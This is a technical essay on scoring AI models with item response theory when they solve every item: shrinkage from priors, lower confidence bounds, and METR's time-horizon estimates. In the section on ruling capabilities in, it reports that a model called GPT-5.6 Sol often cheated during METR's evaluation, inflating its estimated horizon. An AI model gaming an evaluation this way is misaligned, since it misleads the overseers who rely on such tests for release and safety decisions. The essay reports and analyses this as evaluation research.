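The simplest fix is to assign a constant score, such as 5, to every perfect record. This at least makes it obvious that the score came from a rule. But the constant has to exceed the highest score an imperfect record can get, which depends on the length of the test. A constant of 5 works for our ten-item test, where the highest imperfect score is 4.20, but not for a forty-item test, where 39 correct answers give 5.66.

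Another option is to restrict all scores to a fixed interval. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* does this with a prior that is zero outside set limits, and justifies it by arguing that scoring a person means interpolating them into an already calibrated model. This is reasonable for people within the calibrated range, but scoring an AI model stronger than every calibration model requires extrapolation, so the justification no longer applies.

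### What happens as the true ability rises

Each of these rules gives every perfect record on a given set of items the same score. As a model gets stronger, it produces a perfect record more often, and its average score levels off toward that score. The table below shows this for the running example. Each figure is the average score a model of the stated ability would get over many attempts at the ten items, including imperfect ones.

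| True ability | Warm's estimate | 0.3 subtracted from perfect scores | Fence at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Warm's method works very well at 3 and 4, one and two logits above the hardest items. Its estimates are too low by more than a logit at 6 and by three logits at 8. Subtracting 0.3 looks better at 5 only because it happens to give a perfect record a higher score. If 0.01 were subtracted instead, the scores would look excellent at 8 but be far too high at 5.

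These figures also show the limit of Warm's bias correction. The correction removes the leading term of the bias in an expansion that works when the test provides plenty of information. At ability 6, the ten items together provide only about 0.18 units of information, so the theory offers little support for the correction there, even though the estimate remains finite.

The fence does worst here because it is in the wrong place for these models. A fence at 3.5 would be useful information if the evaluator knew that no model could exceed it, but for a model that may be at 5 or 8, it brings back the ceiling the evaluator was trying to get past.

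### Evidence from tests of people

Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk compared fences with maximum likelihood and with EAP scoring, which averages over abilities under a prior. They used 159 mathematics questions from TIMSS 2015, an international school survey, and simulated 5,000 test takers for each of two ability distributions: a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a uniform distribution from −3 to 3. The tests adapted in blocks of 5 to 20 questions over two or three stages, and the study had 48 conditions in all. The typical errors (root-mean-square, in units of ability) for the shortest and longest tests were as follows.

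| Test | Abilities | Maximum likelihood | EAP | Fences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks of 5 | Uniform | 6.02 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Two blocks of 5 | Normal | 4.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Three blocks of 20 | Uniform | 2.52 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Three blocks of 20 | Normal | 1.34 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Fences outperformed plain maximum likelihood in every condition. They gave less biased scores than EAP at extreme abilities, but EAP had the smaller typical error throughout. Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk add that Han's own 2016 comparison, which used tests that adapt after every question, also found very little bias at the extremes.

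A single infinite estimate would make the average error in the maximum-likelihood column infinite, so the software presumably replaced infinity with some large finite number. That replacement probably accounts for much of the column's very large error.

The questions had an average difficulty of 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.53, so simulated test takers with abilities near 3 were well above most of the questions. But nobody in the uniform group was above 3, and the fence in the settings described is at 3.5, so the method had been given roughly the right upper limit on ability. This is good evidence for fences when the evaluator knows the range of abilities in advance, but almost no evidence for using them on a model of unknown strength.

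*Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022) addresses a closer problem. A vertically scaled test puts pupils from many school grades on one scale, so a strong pupil can be far from the middle. The study compared priors of different widths, several methods based on maximum likelihood, and assigned constants, using a simulation and data from a school test in actual use.

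A satisfactory method had to give a pupil with a perfect record a finite score, higher than the score of a pupil with one wrong answer and higher than the difficulty of the questions the perfect pupil had seen. Constants, the likelihood-based methods, and Bayesian scoring with a prior standard deviation of at least 4 met these requirements. The results are similar in our running example. With a prior centered on 0, the score for ten right answers is just below the maximum-likelihood score for nine when the standard deviation is 2, and rises to 5.4 when it is 4.

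These two requirements concern only the order of scores, so a method can satisfy both and still give an estimate several logits from the true ability. They are sensible for a school report, where a child should not get a lower score for answering every item correctly.

*Interactions Between Termination Criteria and Ability Estimators in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) simulated banks of 100 and 500 items with several stopping rules, and found Warm's method the most robust of four estimators overall. In Warm's own 1989 simulations, which assumed that the item difficulties were known exactly, the method also performed better than maximum likelihood and MAP scoring across a wide range of abilities.

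Perfect scores are usually rare in tests of people. Briggs describes a 31-question mathematics test taken by 1,500 pupils. Two answered every question correctly, and the software estimated their ability as infinite. In *Insight orientation scale*, a study of a workplace questionnaire, the fitted model predicts that practically nobody will reach the maximum of 28 points. Warm's method gives that score an estimate of 6.58, with a standard error of 1.60, compared with 5.28 and 0.97 for 27 points. A poor estimate for a perfect score does little harm when hardly anyone gets one, but in the running example a model at ability 6 gets one 83% of the time.

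### Whether to give a number at all

A finite ability estimate is useful both during and after the test. The adaptive software needs a current estimate to choose the next item, but almost any high value will do, because if the items have equal discrimination, every ability above the hardest item's difficulty leads to the same choice. Wright is concerned with summarizing the results afterward. Means and standard deviations can't include infinity, and leaving out the perfect scorers would lower the average. A rough value may be less misleading than leaving them out. For AI models, a median often avoids the need to do either, because it requires only the order of the models, provided that fewer than half of them have perfect records.

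When one model has a perfect score, its measured gain over another model depends on how the evaluator adjusts that score. Suppose last year's model solved nine of the ten items, for a score of 4.20 logits, and this year's model solves all ten. The gain is 0.7 logits if the evaluator subtracts half a point from the perfect score and 2.4 logits if the evaluator subtracts a tenth of a point, even though the models' answers are the same in both cases.

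A chart of progress over time can mislead even more. If every new model answers the same ten items correctly, Warm's method gives them all the same estimate, 5.04. If the evaluator then lengthens the test to forty items of the same difficulty, the next model to answer every item correctly gets 6.39. The chart would show a plateau followed by a jump, even though the models' ability may not have levelled off or jumped.

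For a model known to be outside the calibrated range, the evidence supports only a lower bound on ability, and none of these substitutes is a defensible estimate. If a database or software requires a finite value, Warm's estimate is probably the best choice, because it applies the same rule to perfect and imperfect records and leaves the evaluator no fraction or fence to tune. The evaluator should use it for every model in the comparison, record the number and difficulty of the items with it, and flag the perfect records so that nobody later averages or plots them as ordinary measurements.

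## How the prior pulls a strong model toward the calibration models

Most adaptive tests of AI models give a finite score even to a model that answers every question correctly, because they use a prior in scoring. The prior usually describes the abilities of the calibration models, so a much stronger model gets a score that is too low.

### Two estimates from one posterior

Multiplying the likelihood of the answers by the prior gives, up to a constant, the *posterior*, which is the distribution of ability once the answers are in:

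posterior(θ) ∝ L(θ) × prior(θ)

The MAP estimate is the ability at the posterior's peak, and the EAP estimate is the posterior's average. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) notes that under a flat prior, which favors no ability over any other, the MAP estimate is the maximum-likelihood estimate. With a flat prior, the MAP estimate for a perfect record is therefore infinite again.

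The usual prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses it for MAP scores, and Zheng and colleagues use it for EAP scores in their medical benchmark. Under this prior, the probability of an ability above 5 is about one in 3.5 million. That is reasonable for a model drawn at random from the population that set the scale, but not for a new frontier model when that population is last year's models.

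The size of the pull is easy to derive for n items of equal difficulty and discrimination 1, all solved, under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance V. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

n ln P(θ) − θ²/(2V)

and its slope is n(1 − P(θ)) − θ/V. The first term is the upward push from the correct answers, and the second is the prior's pull back toward 0. They balance at the MAP estimate:

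θ = nV(1 − P(θ))

The number of solved items and the variance appear only as a product, so quadrupling either one moves the estimate by the same amount.

In the running example, with ten items of difficulty 2, the equation gives 2.90 for a perfect record. It gives 4.15 with forty items, or with ten items and a prior variance of 4. The EAP estimate for ten items is 2.94, so switching from MAP to EAP barely reduces the prior's pull.

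The highest possible score on these ten items is 2.90, for solving all of them, because any failure lowers the estimate. The strongest calibration model, with ability 2, would typically solve five and score 1.42. A new model with ability 6 is four logits stronger but scores at most 1.5 higher. The posterior gives less than a one in a thousand chance that the new model's ability is above 5.

Adding more items of the same kind raises the estimate slowly. It reaches 6 only after 334 correct answers in a row, and a model whose true ability is 6 would fail about six of those items on average.

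### Why the shrunken score looks precise

When an ability estimate is too low, the items look better matched to the model than they are, so the computed standard error is too small. After forty correct answers, the software estimates the model's ability at 4.15 and computes a standard error of 0.52. At ability 6, the same forty items give a standard error of 1.19, and a model with that ability answers all forty correctly about half the time.

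For a perfect record, the item information at the MAP estimate is nP(1 − P), which equals θP/V by the shrinkage equation. A tighter prior therefore makes a given estimate look more precise. Ten items with a prior variance of 4 also give an estimate of 4.15, but the standard error is twice as large, at 1.04.

This can end a test too early. With a standard normal prior and a target standard error of 0.5, the test can stop after 52 correct answers on items of difficulty 2. Reaching that precision at ability 6 would take 227 of these items. Steep items can end the test even sooner. After two correct answers on items of difficulty 2 and discrimination 3, the estimate is 2.19 and the reported standard error is already 0.49.

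Li and colleagues compute the standard error for ATLAS's stopping rule at the EAP estimate, so the rule has this weakness, though their minimum of 30 items prevents the most extreme cases. Hofmann and colleagues demonstrate an optional rule for Fluid Benchmarking that stops the test when the standard error falls below the average gap between neighboring models on the leaderboard. The rule used about 20 items at some points in one model's training and more than 80 at others. Stopping early in this way is reasonable inside the calibrated range, but above it the rule could end the test before the items have measured the model that precisely.

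A shrunken score can also hide the need for harder items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a test that scores new models by EAP and generates new items when, for example, the estimate falls outside the range of the reference models. If the strongest reference model were at 3, an estimate of 2.90 would not meet that condition, even if the new model's true ability were 6.

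Zheng and colleagues simulated 3,600 test takers with abilities spread evenly from −3.5 to 3.5, but the medical questions had difficulties only from −1.11 to 1.44. Tests that stopped at a standard error of 0.5 had a typical error of 0.72. Shrinkage can account for most of the difference. If the reported standard error counts the prior, the prior supplies one of the four units of information needed to stop and pulls each estimate about a quarter of the way to 0. Together with ordinary noise, that would give a typical error of about 0.67.

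### When the whole population has moved

Choi measured the cost of shrinkage for a population much stronger than the one behind the prior. The simulation had 1,500 test takers and 25 items, with 20 repetitions of each condition. It compared the ordinary logistic model with Choi's bounded 0-to-1 model and with the plain proportion of correct answers. Each method had to recover the proportion of the whole bank that a test taker would be expected to solve. The typical errors were:

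| Condition | Proportion correct | Ordinary model | Bounded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bank, population mean 0 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Twelve easy items only | 0.238 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| Whole bank, population mean 3 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.068 |

With the population at 3, counting correct answers did better than both models. Choi says shrinkage only does harm in that condition. It hurt the bounded model less because that model's prior can pull an estimate only as far as the middle of the 0-to-1 scale, while a normal prior has no such limit.

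The comparison favors the simple count because the target is itself an expected proportion on the same items. The middle row also shows why an adaptive test can't just report the proportion correct, since different models answer different items. But if an evaluator gives every strong model the same complete set of hard items, the proportion solved is a useful check on the ability estimate, and no prior affects it.

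Recalibrating with stronger models does not remove the prior's influence, because calibration normally uses a prior too. The fitting procedure forces the new population back into the shape the prior prescribes. Choi found that using a stronger population moved the bounded model's estimates far more than keeping only the easier or harder half of the items, which moved them by at most 1.5% of their spread.

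Some evidence also comes from real models. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random instead of by date. They report the size of the errors but not their direction, and later models are not always stronger, so shrinkage may explain only part of the increase.

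### The strongest models in the medical benchmark

Zheng and colleagues justify the standard normal prior as the distribution of the population used for calibration. Here that population was medical students, and the leading language models were about two standard deviations above its average. One would expect their adaptive scores to be too low, but they were higher than the scores from the full bank:

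| Model | Score on all 2,815 questions | Adaptive score | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2.25 | 2.42 | 73 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.24 | 2.36 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.17 | 2.34 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 59 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 1.91 | 2.17 | 54 |

The prior barely affects the full-bank scores. o1 failed about 262 of the 2,815 questions, and with that much evidence the prior moves its estimate by less than 0.01.

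The adaptive scores are harder to explain. By the same calculation as for the simulations, the prior should have supplied about a tenth of the information and lowered o1's score by roughly 0.2, but something more than offset that. The strong models probably saw many of the same questions, since they were all near the top of the question bank's range, and language models may find those questions easier than medical students do.

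The individual adaptive scores also warrant some caution. The study reports that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. But some adjacent models' scores differ by only 0.01, while the adaptive standard errors were around 0.3, so even a very good test should have swapped a few of them.

Shrinkage does appear when the questions are chosen at random. For each model, Zheng and colleagues drew as many random questions as its adaptive test had used, and averaged the scores over 100 runs. The models above 2 scored clearly too low, and o1 fell from first place to third. Random questions give less information about a strong model than well-chosen ones, so the prior has more influence.

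A model two standard deviations above the prior's center can still get a reasonable score if it fails one question in ten. Those failures stop the likelihood from rising forever as ability increases, which it does when a model answers every question correctly.

### Wider, shifted and heavy-tailed priors

An evaluator who doesn't want the standard normal prior can move its center, widen it, or choose a distribution with heavier tails. These are the MAP estimates for a perfect record in the running example:

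| Prior | 10 items | 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.90 | 4.15 |
| Normal, mean 1.5, standard deviation 1 | 3.43 | 4.51 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 4.15 | 5.36 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.47 | 6.19 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 5 | 5.75 | 6.96 |

Moving the prior's center up by 1.5 raises the estimate from ten items by only about half a logit, because a prior with a standard deviation of 1 still gives little weight to abilities far from its new center.

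Widening the prior has a larger effect. *Dynamic Bayesian Item Response Model with Decomposition (D-BIRD)* (2025) uses a prior standard deviation of 5 for baseline estimates of school pupils' ability. A prior this wide exerts only a weak pull, but it makes early estimates unstable. After one correct answer to an item of difficulty 0, the estimate is 2.3, compared with 0.40 under the standard normal prior. That single answer would lead an adaptive test to move a model of unknown strength almost straight to its hardest items.

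The Student t distribution avoids much of this trade-off. Its pull toward 0 is 4θ/(3 + θ²), which weakens once the ability passes about 1.7, while the pull of a normal prior keeps growing in proportion to the distance. After one correct answer to an item of difficulty 0, the estimate under the t prior is 0.33, slightly closer to 0 than under the standard normal. After ten correct answers on the hard items, it is 4.47, because the t prior gives extreme abilities a low but not negligible probability. Of these generic priors, I would choose the t for running the test.

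The same ten correct answers give ability estimates from 2.90 to 5.75, depending on the prior chosen before the test, so none of these estimates measures ability above the range of the item bank. Widening the prior further doesn't help, because the estimate keeps rising without limit.

### Priors predicted from other information

The evaluator often knows something about a new model, such as its release date, training compute or results on other tests. A prior built from this information can be centered on the model's likely ability.

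A new model's release date is the easiest information to use when setting the prior. *BRIDGE* (2026) links item difficulty to the time people need for a task, and argues that if capability grows exponentially, ability on the logit scale grows linearly. An evaluator could extend that line to the new model's release date and center the prior on the ability it predicts.

In the running example, with a forecast of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, ten correct answers give an estimate of 4.66. With a forecast of 6, the same answers give 6.15. Most of the estimate comes from the forecast, and the test adds only 0.66 in one case and 0.15 in the other. If an evaluator scores each year's model this way and the forecasts rise steadily, a chart of the results will show steady progress even if every model simply answers all ten questions correctly.

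*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) avoids this. It re-estimates the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It uses release dates only to plot the results, not to fit the statistical model, so the growth in its chart comes from the AI models' answers.

The forecast may also be wrong. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they described the past equally well but gave different forecasts. The 95% interval for the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 under the linear curve, and from July 2028 to March 2032 under the quadratic one. A prior based on one of these curves should be wide enough to allow for the others.

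The same objection applies to basing the prior on training compute. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) connects scaling laws to ability, which could be used to forecast a new model's ability, but a score based partly on that forecast would be poor evidence of whether extra compute still increases ability.

Results on other tests are a better basis for the prior, because they come from the new model itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, so results on a harder benchmark could inform the prior for an easier one. This assumes that the two tests measure much the same ability, and the divergence between Amber-6.7B's scores shows that this isn't guaranteed. The evaluator also can't present the combined score as independent confirmation of the other benchmark. Another aim of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is to detect sudden accelerations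 in capability, and a prior based on smooth growth would make those look smaller.

*Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024) centers the prior for a student's next physics test on the result of their last one. In simulations, this made ability estimates more accurate and kept the bias from growing for students whose ability was far from 0.

Reusing a student's last posterior as the next prior works less well if the student has improved a lot since the last test. Choi simulated 1,200 learners over six occasions with five items each. Reusing each posterior unchanged gave a typical error of 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale at the end, and the reported uncertainty was a quarter of the actual error. Using a fresh prior every time gave an error of 0.12, and widening the old posterior before reusing it gave 0.11.

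Predicting growth worked even better when the predicted shape was roughly right. In another of Choi's simulations, a prior that extended each learner's trend in a straight line on the log-odds scale cut the final error from 0.144 to 0.068, though it overstated its precision. But for learners who stayed on a plateau and then improved late, the same method doubled the error, from 0.127 to 0.263, and its reported uncertainty was only 28% of the actual error. The earlier results contained no sign of the late improvement. A sudden jump by a new AI model would be the same kind of case, and evaluators would particularly want to notice it.

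### Why keep a prior at all

The main argument for a prior is that it stabilizes the ability estimate. Without one, a few lucky or careless answers on a short test can make the estimate far too high or too low. Li and colleagues chose EAP scoring during the test because they found it more stable than Warm's estimator when there are few answers.

Choi compared the methods in a simulated adaptive test in which 400 people each answered 20 of 60 items on the bounded scale. Interim maximum-likelihood estimates hit the end of the scale 1,036 times, while EAP estimates never did. The typical error among the top fifth was 0.058 with maximum likelihood and 0.051 with EAP. The extreme interim estimates did limited harm in this simulation, but using EAP to avoid them had almost no drawback.

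Shrinkage can also improve final scores when the prior describes the test takers well. In a separate simulation with 2,000 people and 20 items, Choi found typical errors of 0.084 for EAP, 0.085 for MAP and 0.093 for maximum likelihood. For the strongest fifth, EAP scores were too low by 0.036 on average, MAP scores by 0.019, and maximum-likelihood scores by almost nothing. The Bayesian methods reduce noise overall but add a small bias at the extremes. This tradeoff is worthwhile when scoring a whole population, but not when the only test taker of interest is the strongest.

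An evaluator can use the prior to choose items and drop it for the final score. Li and colleagues already use two estimators, EAP during the adaptive test and Warm's method for the reference scores from the whole bank. For a model near the top, the most useful extra step is to recompute the final estimate by maximum likelihood. If the new estimate is close to the Bayesian score, the prior had little effect. If it goes to infinity, only the prior was keeping the score finite.

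## Reporting a score that the test cannot bound from above

When a perfect record has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, an evaluator can still calculate the lowest ability that would give a model a reasonable chance of producing that record. The evaluator reports this lower bound as "at least 3.05 logits" instead of a point estimate.

### A lower bound from a perfect record

To find the bound, the evaluator looks for the ability at which a perfect record would be just rare enough to count as surprising, by convention one time in twenty. For n items of equal difficulty, this is the ability that satisfies

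P(θ)ⁿ = 0.05

In the running example of ten items with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1, a model has a 5% chance of a perfect score if its chance of success on each item is the tenth root of 0.05, or 0.741. The corresponding ability is 2 + ln(0.741/0.259), or 3.05. With forty items, the chance per item is 0.928 and the bound is 4.55. A model with ability below the bound would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% bound because it can be wrong only by being too high.

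If the items differ in difficulty, the evaluator multiplies the chances of solving each one and finds the ability at which the product is 0.05. Ten more solved items of difficulty 2 would raise the lower bound from 3.05 to 3.82, while ten of difficulty 1 would raise it only to 3.43.

Both bounds are higher than the MAP scores under a standard normal prior, which were 2.90 for ten items and 4.15 for forty. A model at 2.90 would solve all ten items only 3% of the time, and a model at 4.15 would solve all forty about 1% of the time. A shrunken score that makes the observed answers this improbable is hard to defend unless the evaluator has good reason to think the prior fits the new model.

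The same method works for imperfect records. The lower bound is the ability at which a model would do at least this well 5% of the time, and the upper bound is the ability at which a model would do this badly or worse 5% of the time.

| Items solved out of ten | Lower 95% bound | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.57 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| 8 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 5.27 |
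| 9 | 2.43 | 4.20 | 7.27 |
| 10 | 3.05 | infinite | none |

The upper bound is three logits above the estimate when the model has failed one item, and there is no upper bound when it has failed none. The lower bound rises by only about half a logit with each extra success, so one doubtful item can't move it far.

The lower bound for a perfect record rises with the length of the test, as Warm's estimate does, so it is a poor basis for ranking models or charting progress. If a chart has to include the bound, an arrow pointing up from it is less misleading than a dot.

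### What the bound assumes

The calculation multiplies probabilities, so it treats the answers as independent. If the ten items are variants of three problems, they may provide only as much evidence as three answers, and the bound falls to 1.46. Repeated attempts at the same item have this problem too. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Four attempts at each of ten items should therefore not count as forty independent answers.

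Guessing also lowers the bound. If a model has a 0.25 chance of guessing each item correctly, ten correct answers show only that its ability is at least 2.64. A calibration error shared by all the items shifts the bound by the same amount, so if all ten are half a logit easier than their ratings, the true bound is half a logit lower.

If the adaptive software always picks the most informative item, only one sequence of items can lead to a perfect record, so the chance of that record is still the product of the chances of answering each item correctly. For imperfect records, the later items depend on which earlier ones the model missed, so the evaluator has to find the bounds by simulating the test.

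The bound is in logits and lies above the strongest calibration model, so it relies on the untested upper part of the logistic curve. An evaluator can also report a lower bound on the model's success rate, which depends on neither the curve nor an ability scale. Ten correct answers out of ten show, at the same 95% level, that the model solves at least 74% of items like these, and forty out of forty show that it solves at least 93%.

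A complete entry for the running example might read: "The model's ability is at least 3.05 logits (one-sided 95% confidence). It solved all 10 items it was given, each of difficulty 2, so its success rate on such items is at least 74%. The test gives no upper bound." This entry shows readers how little evidence supports the estimate, which they could not tell from a score of 5.04 from Warm's method alone.

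### METR's time horizons

The best-documented real case of a test that could no longer bound a score from above comes from METR. METR gives every model the same fixed suite of software tasks, so its test is not adaptive. It estimates a task's difficulty from the time a skilled person needs to complete it, whereas an ordinary calibration would use the answers of earlier AI models.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It says nothing about how long the model itself works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks and 12 frontier models. The formula in METR's own account is

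P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the AI model's time horizon and β is a slope. This is the two-parameter model with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the AI model instead of the item. METR fits a separate curve for each AI model and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve.

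The suite has few long tasks. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). People completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the times for the rest are estimates. No task is longer than 30 hours.

Adding long tasks helped for a while. The previous version had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper end of the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 such tasks, the upper end was about 12 hours, or 2.3 times the estimate.

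That gain disappeared with the next model. In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that after METR corrected a mistake in the fit, the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is a little less than half the estimate, which is ordinary for this suite, but the upper end is more than five times the estimate.

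Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR measures a model by finding tasks it can do and tasks it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or twenty.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The same day, it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

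"At least 16 hours" was a sensible thing to publish, but 16 hours is the point where METR stops trusting the suite. The 95% lower bound is about 8.5 hours, which is the better figure for a reader who needs a statistical guarantee.

The upper end of the interval is even less reliable. It is lower for Mythos Preview (55 hours) than for Opus 4.6 (66 hours), although Mythos Preview has the higher estimate. Both limits are well beyond the length of the longest task, so they depend on the shape of the fitted curve where there is no data.

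A result with no usable upper end is also weak evidence for any specific prediction it agrees with. A month before METR's result, Donahue (2026) compared general capability scores with time horizons for 19 models in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* and predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos. METR's result is compatible with this prediction, but it would have been just as compatible with a prediction of 40 hours.

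### How a penalty on the slope raised the estimates

The mistake that METR corrected on March 3, 2026 was in the fitting procedure. The software was supposed to find the values of h and β that made the observed results most probable, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². This common technique, called regularization, keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow.

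A shallow curve shifts the time horizon of a strong model upward. Suppose a model solves 80% of four-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. The data then fix the curve at four hours, and the slope determines how far away the 50% point is:

h = 4 × 4^(1/β) hours

Lowering the slope from 1.2 to 1 raises the time horizon from 12.7 hours to 16. For a weak model that solves 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers the time horizon from 19 minutes to 15.

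METR's penalty constrained the slope but not ability, so it pushed the strongest models' estimates up, away from the rest. A prior on ability would pull them down. When METR made the penalty negligible, the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less.

### Other reasonable curves

The correction led Alexander Barry to check, in an analysis for METR, how much other choices mattered. A steep logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. Fitting these failures makes the curve shallower, which raises the 50% time horizon.

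Barry showed this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. This record is strictly better than the real one, but the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry then tried about ten other ways to fit the results. Some capped the success rate just below 100%, some used curves with thicker tails, and some assumed only that the curve was smooth or steadily declining. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. Replacing the 50% horizon with the 80% horizon, which lies well inside the range of the tasks, would therefore not remove the dependence on the choice of curve.

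A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models gave the best predictions for task families left out of the fit. It puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope predicts better, and improved on it by letting difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. But much of that improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it doesn't settle which curve is right for the models with the longest time horizons.

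Leaving out public tasks made an even larger difference. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model might have seen those tasks in training. Without them, the estimates for most models moved by 5–10%, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. Barry suspects that the model is good at this kind of optimization work and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. That seems more likely than memorization, but it is still a reason to doubt the 12-hour figure.

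Nearly all of these alternatives lower the 50% estimate, though most stay inside METR's published interval, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. When Barry used only private tasks and made a rough correction for noise in the human task times, four curves gave estimates between 5.1 and 5.6 hours, close to the lower end of the published interval, 5.3 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reports in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including the uncertainty in those human times widens the intervals by 14%. A careful evaluator would therefore compute the lower bound under several curves and report the lowest.

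### Ruling a capability in or out

Suppose a safety policy requires extra safeguards for any model with an ability above 4. Forty correct answers out of forty show an ability of at least 4.55, so the safeguards apply. Ten out of ten show an ability of at least 3.05, so the model could still be above or below 4. No number of correct answers can show that the model is below 4.

A lower bound can therefore show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. To show that, evaluators need tasks that require the capability, and the model must try them properly and fail for lack of ability. Before a full run, METR uses a separate set of tasks to choose suitable tools for the model, and afterwards it checks whether the model had enough computation to finish. Without such checks, the model may have failed only because the evaluator used it badly.

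Ruling in a capability requires that the model's successes be genuine. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in METR's evaluation. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end rose by a factor of 285, but the lower end rose by a factor of only 2.6. METR did not consider either estimate robust, but even the stricter scoring supports the claim that the model can handle some tasks of several hours.

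The release decision also required a claim that the models' capabilities were below certain thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, a level that calls for added safeguards. It says that none of them reaches the High threshold in AI self-improvement. METR separately concluded that Sol did not meet the more severe Critical threshold for self-improvement and would not enable fully automated AI research.

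METR could not base that conclusion on the time horizon, because one scoring method gave more than 270 hours. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion may well have been right, but readers should know that the evidence against the capability came from outside the test.

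### Are evaluators running out of upper bounds?

AI developers often justify a release partly by showing that the model lacks some dangerous capability. As models improve, they fail fewer of the available tasks, and harder tasks take longer to write and check. A new benchmark may be nearly solved by the time it is ready. Some argue that if this continues, evaluators will soon have no benchmark that can show what a leading model cannot do.

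The cost of long tasks supports this. METR pays people at least $50 an hour to complete tasks while it times them, and Lee calculates that a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Fifty such tasks, each completed by one person, would take 8,000 hours of skilled work and cost at least $400,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

Anthropic had already run into this problem with Opus 4.6, which reached the top of the company's automated tests for advanced research ability. Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. Their answer is relevant evidence, but outsiders have reason to be wary of it because the developer was surveying its own staff about its own product.

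One reply is to pay for the harder tasks anyway. Lee estimates that tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours would keep METR's test useful for at least a couple more years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer tasks. Yet in the title of METR's own account, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

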